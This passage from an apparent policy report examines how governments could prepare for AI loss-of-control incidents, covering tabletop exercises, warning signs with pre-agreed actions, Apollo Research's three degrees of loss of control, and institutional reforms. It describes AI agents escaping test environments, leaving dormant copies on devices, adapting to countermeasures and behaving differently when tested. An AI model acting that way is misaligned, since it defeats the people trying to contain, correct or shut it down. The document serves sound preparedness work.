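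The players' main problem was working out who was responsible. They wanted to respond forcefully if China had attacked, to deter it from acting in the Taiwan Strait, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI system had escaped, and they couldn't do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but didn't know which systems those were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

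These are gaps that a government could fill before a crisis without estimating its chance. A full exercise could measure how large they are.

| Task | What officials would have to do | What the exercise could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Tell an escaped AI from a state or a criminal gang | Hours until agencies agree |
| Authority | Order a company to stop a model or close a data centre | Whether the order is legal and who can sign it |
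| Shutdown | Isolate the affected systems and leave the rest running | How many of them operators can find |
| Continuity | Run hospitals and water supplies without networks | Days until a service fails |
| Restart | Check that no copy of the AI survives | Whether anyone can vouch for a cleaned system |

The RAND sessions are better evidence of what officials would ask than of what would work. RAND wrote the scenario, and current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 seats. Other exercises have included more officials but covered a different danger. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals used a fictional AI model, funded by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. The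 players had no agreed criteria for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding.

In July 2026, US lawmakers took part in a war game that simulated AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The simulation in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* posed a harder problem, because participants had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. The Federation of American Scientists lists government war games on loss of control among its policy options.

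Britain recently ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest ever pandemic simulation, and plans a large home defence exercise, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK to hold largest home defence exercise in decades*. An AI exercise on that scale would show far more than a two-hour discussion, because staff would have to switch systems off. Exercises help only if someone acts on the results, however. Britain's coronavirus rehearsal in 2016 exposed gaps in its plans, but the country was still badly prepared in 2020.

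### Planning for shared consequences

A hospital that loses power needs a generator, whether the cause is a storm, a hacker or an AI system. The RAND players similarly wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. A government can plan for such consequences while its experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause them.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, though the listing doesn't show how well they have prepared.

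*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system deliberately works against people. In an accident, such as when trading agents drive one another into a spiral, disconnecting the systems ends the problem, so automatic circuit breakers work well. An adversarial system would adapt to each countermeasure, so responders need a planned series of increasingly strong steps and someone with the authority to order them.

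Emergency plans usually aim to restore services quickly, as engineers do with power and networks after a storm. But an escaped AI system needs power, networks and data centres to operate, so restoring them early could restart it. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on many devices, and wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax containment. That could keep essential services off for much longer than an ordinary emergency plan assumes.

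Backups are still valuable in such a case because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know that people will have food, medicine and some electricity during it. The backups would have to work without the compromised networks, for example through hand-operated switches. None of this helps if regaining control is already impossible, so for that outcome Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening infrastructure in advance.

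### Warning signs with actions attached

Officials who can't say how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on what would make them worry more. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) borrow "indications and warning", a method from military intelligence in which analysts decide beforehand which signs would point to an attack. The method is most useful if trouble builds slowly, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on the same work suggests that loss of control probably wouldn't happen overnight.

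An indicator is much more useful with an action attached. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A government could agree on a set of thresholds like this one.

| Warning sign | Action agreed in advance |
|---|---|
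| A model beats the hardest official cyber test | Rescore every cyber entry within a month |
| An agent escapes a test environment and staff stop it | Developer reports within a day and outside experts investigate |
| Copies of an agent are running on machines that nobody can identify | Ministers meet, and the developer suspends related models |
| An AI system disrupts an essential service and operators can't stop it | Operators isolate the affected networks |

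These conditions would commit the government in much the same way that developers' capability thresholds commit the company. By December 2026, models had met the condition in the top row, and agents had met the one in the second row several times.

Finance offers some evidence that automatic triggers work. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, without anyone having to approve the halts. But a share index is easy to measure, whereas Somani and colleagues warn that AI models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a dangerous system might not activate a trigger.

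False alarms are a problem too, because officials who suspend a valuable service unnecessarily may hesitate the next time. The early actions should therefore cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and more disruptive ones should be kept for stronger signs. For any policy that relies on waiting for evidence, the Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether the evidence will arrive in time to change course.

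The government also needs the power to act. A September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the government lacked the necessary powers to intervene in an AI crisis, according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Ministers have since announced a call for views on updating the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's main law on emergencies. For crises that cross borders, Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends protocols that international organisations can activate without waiting for states to agree.

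### Three degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" is too broad for one register entry, since it can cover both a brief escape and human extinction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, propose three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, for example human extinction.

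A review of 130 works found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction.

The line between a deviation and bounded loss of control is based on the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. Officials can therefore decide whether an AI incident belongs on a national list based on its consequences, as they would for other hazards. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, argues that treating all three degrees of loss of control alike could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious crises.

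A set of entries based on the three degrees could look like this.

| Degree | Scenario | Where to record it | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | An agent leaves its test environment and staff stop it the same day | Developer's register, with a report to government | Fix the cause and count the incidents |
| Bounded | Escaped agents cut off power to several cities for two weeks | National register, as an acute risk | Rehearse shutdown and recovery |
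| Strict | An AI system permanently ends human control and people die out | National list of extreme risks | Prevention, since no response would be possible |

Register entries can also include the developer's controls. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to examine where a system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An official can ask whether an agent needs access to the power grid without knowing how likely it is to misuse that access.

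The boundaries need revision before a government adopts them. The 2011 assessment used a much lower threshold, $100 million, for floods and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Apollo's scheme would class a $500 million blackout caused by an AI system as a deviation, but the same blackout caused by a hacker would have been a national-level event under the 2011 assessment. The middle category is also very wide, with an upper limit of $550 trillion that is almost 400,000 times the lower limit. A register would need several entries within it to avoid repeating the fault of Britain's top impact band.

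Stix and colleagues also use economic damage as a measure of both severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. They acknowledge that it may not be a perfect measure. It works badly for a permanent loss of control that causes little economic damage, such as a prosperous society in which people no longer make the important decisions. They left human disempowerment out of the study because it is so uncertain, and officials would have to add it themselves.

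### Changing who is responsible

Better methods won't help if nobody has to use them, so some proposals would change institutions instead.

With a separate register for extreme risks, officials would not have to fit an AI catastrophe onto a scale designed for floods. The register could cover 30 years, include impacts up to extinction and accept entries without a likelihood score. The US Congress ordered a similar assessment of six global hazards in 2022, and it treated loss of control seriously. The Dutch list of wild cards is a smaller example. But a separate list is easy to ignore, as Britain's departmental AI register suggests, so its most serious entries should also appear in the main register.

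An independent national risk officer could challenge departments that leave a risk out of the national register. In 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk planning and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience both called for a government chief risk officer, and Boyd and Wilson have proposed a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks in New Zealand. For AI, the officer could ask why there was no entry for loss of control and publish the answer. The UK Government (2026) has introduced five chief resilience officers, but they work in local forums and don't decide what goes in the register.

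The best evidence for a national risk officer comes from banking. In 2013 the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli found that American banks with strong, independent risk managers before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and less extreme losses during it. But cautious banks may simply have hired stronger risk managers, and a bank knows far more about bad loans than a government does about AI. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't overrule them. A national risk officer with only that power would depend on ministers being embarrassed to reject the advice.

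The American law of 2022, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, is the clearest test of a legal duty to assess global catastrophes. It didn't bind the officials who wrote later lists. A stronger law would therefore require them to include each named hazard or explain in public why they had not. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar asked 24 American specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure and found limited optimism about their feasibility (*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026).

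The Federation of American Scientists has suggested that the US government bring together its intelligence and planning on AI risk in a single hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The hub would have clear responsibility for managing the risk of an AI catastrophe. But other departments might then assume that AI was no longer their concern, even though they run the power stations and hospitals that an AI system might disrupt.

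Publishing the assumptions behind a register would take fewer resources than any of these methods. Like Boyd and Wilson, the Federation of American Scientists favours making assumptions explicit, and it also wants policymakers to say what evidence would change their minds. For AI, officials would publish the scenario they considered, the time window, the likelihood they assumed and why they included or rejected the scenario. Critics could then challenge particular assumptions, as they did with the Reactor Safety Study. Some details would have to stay secret, such as which power stations are easiest to attack, but officials could list the risks they had rejected, with a one-sentence explanation for each, without helping an attacker.
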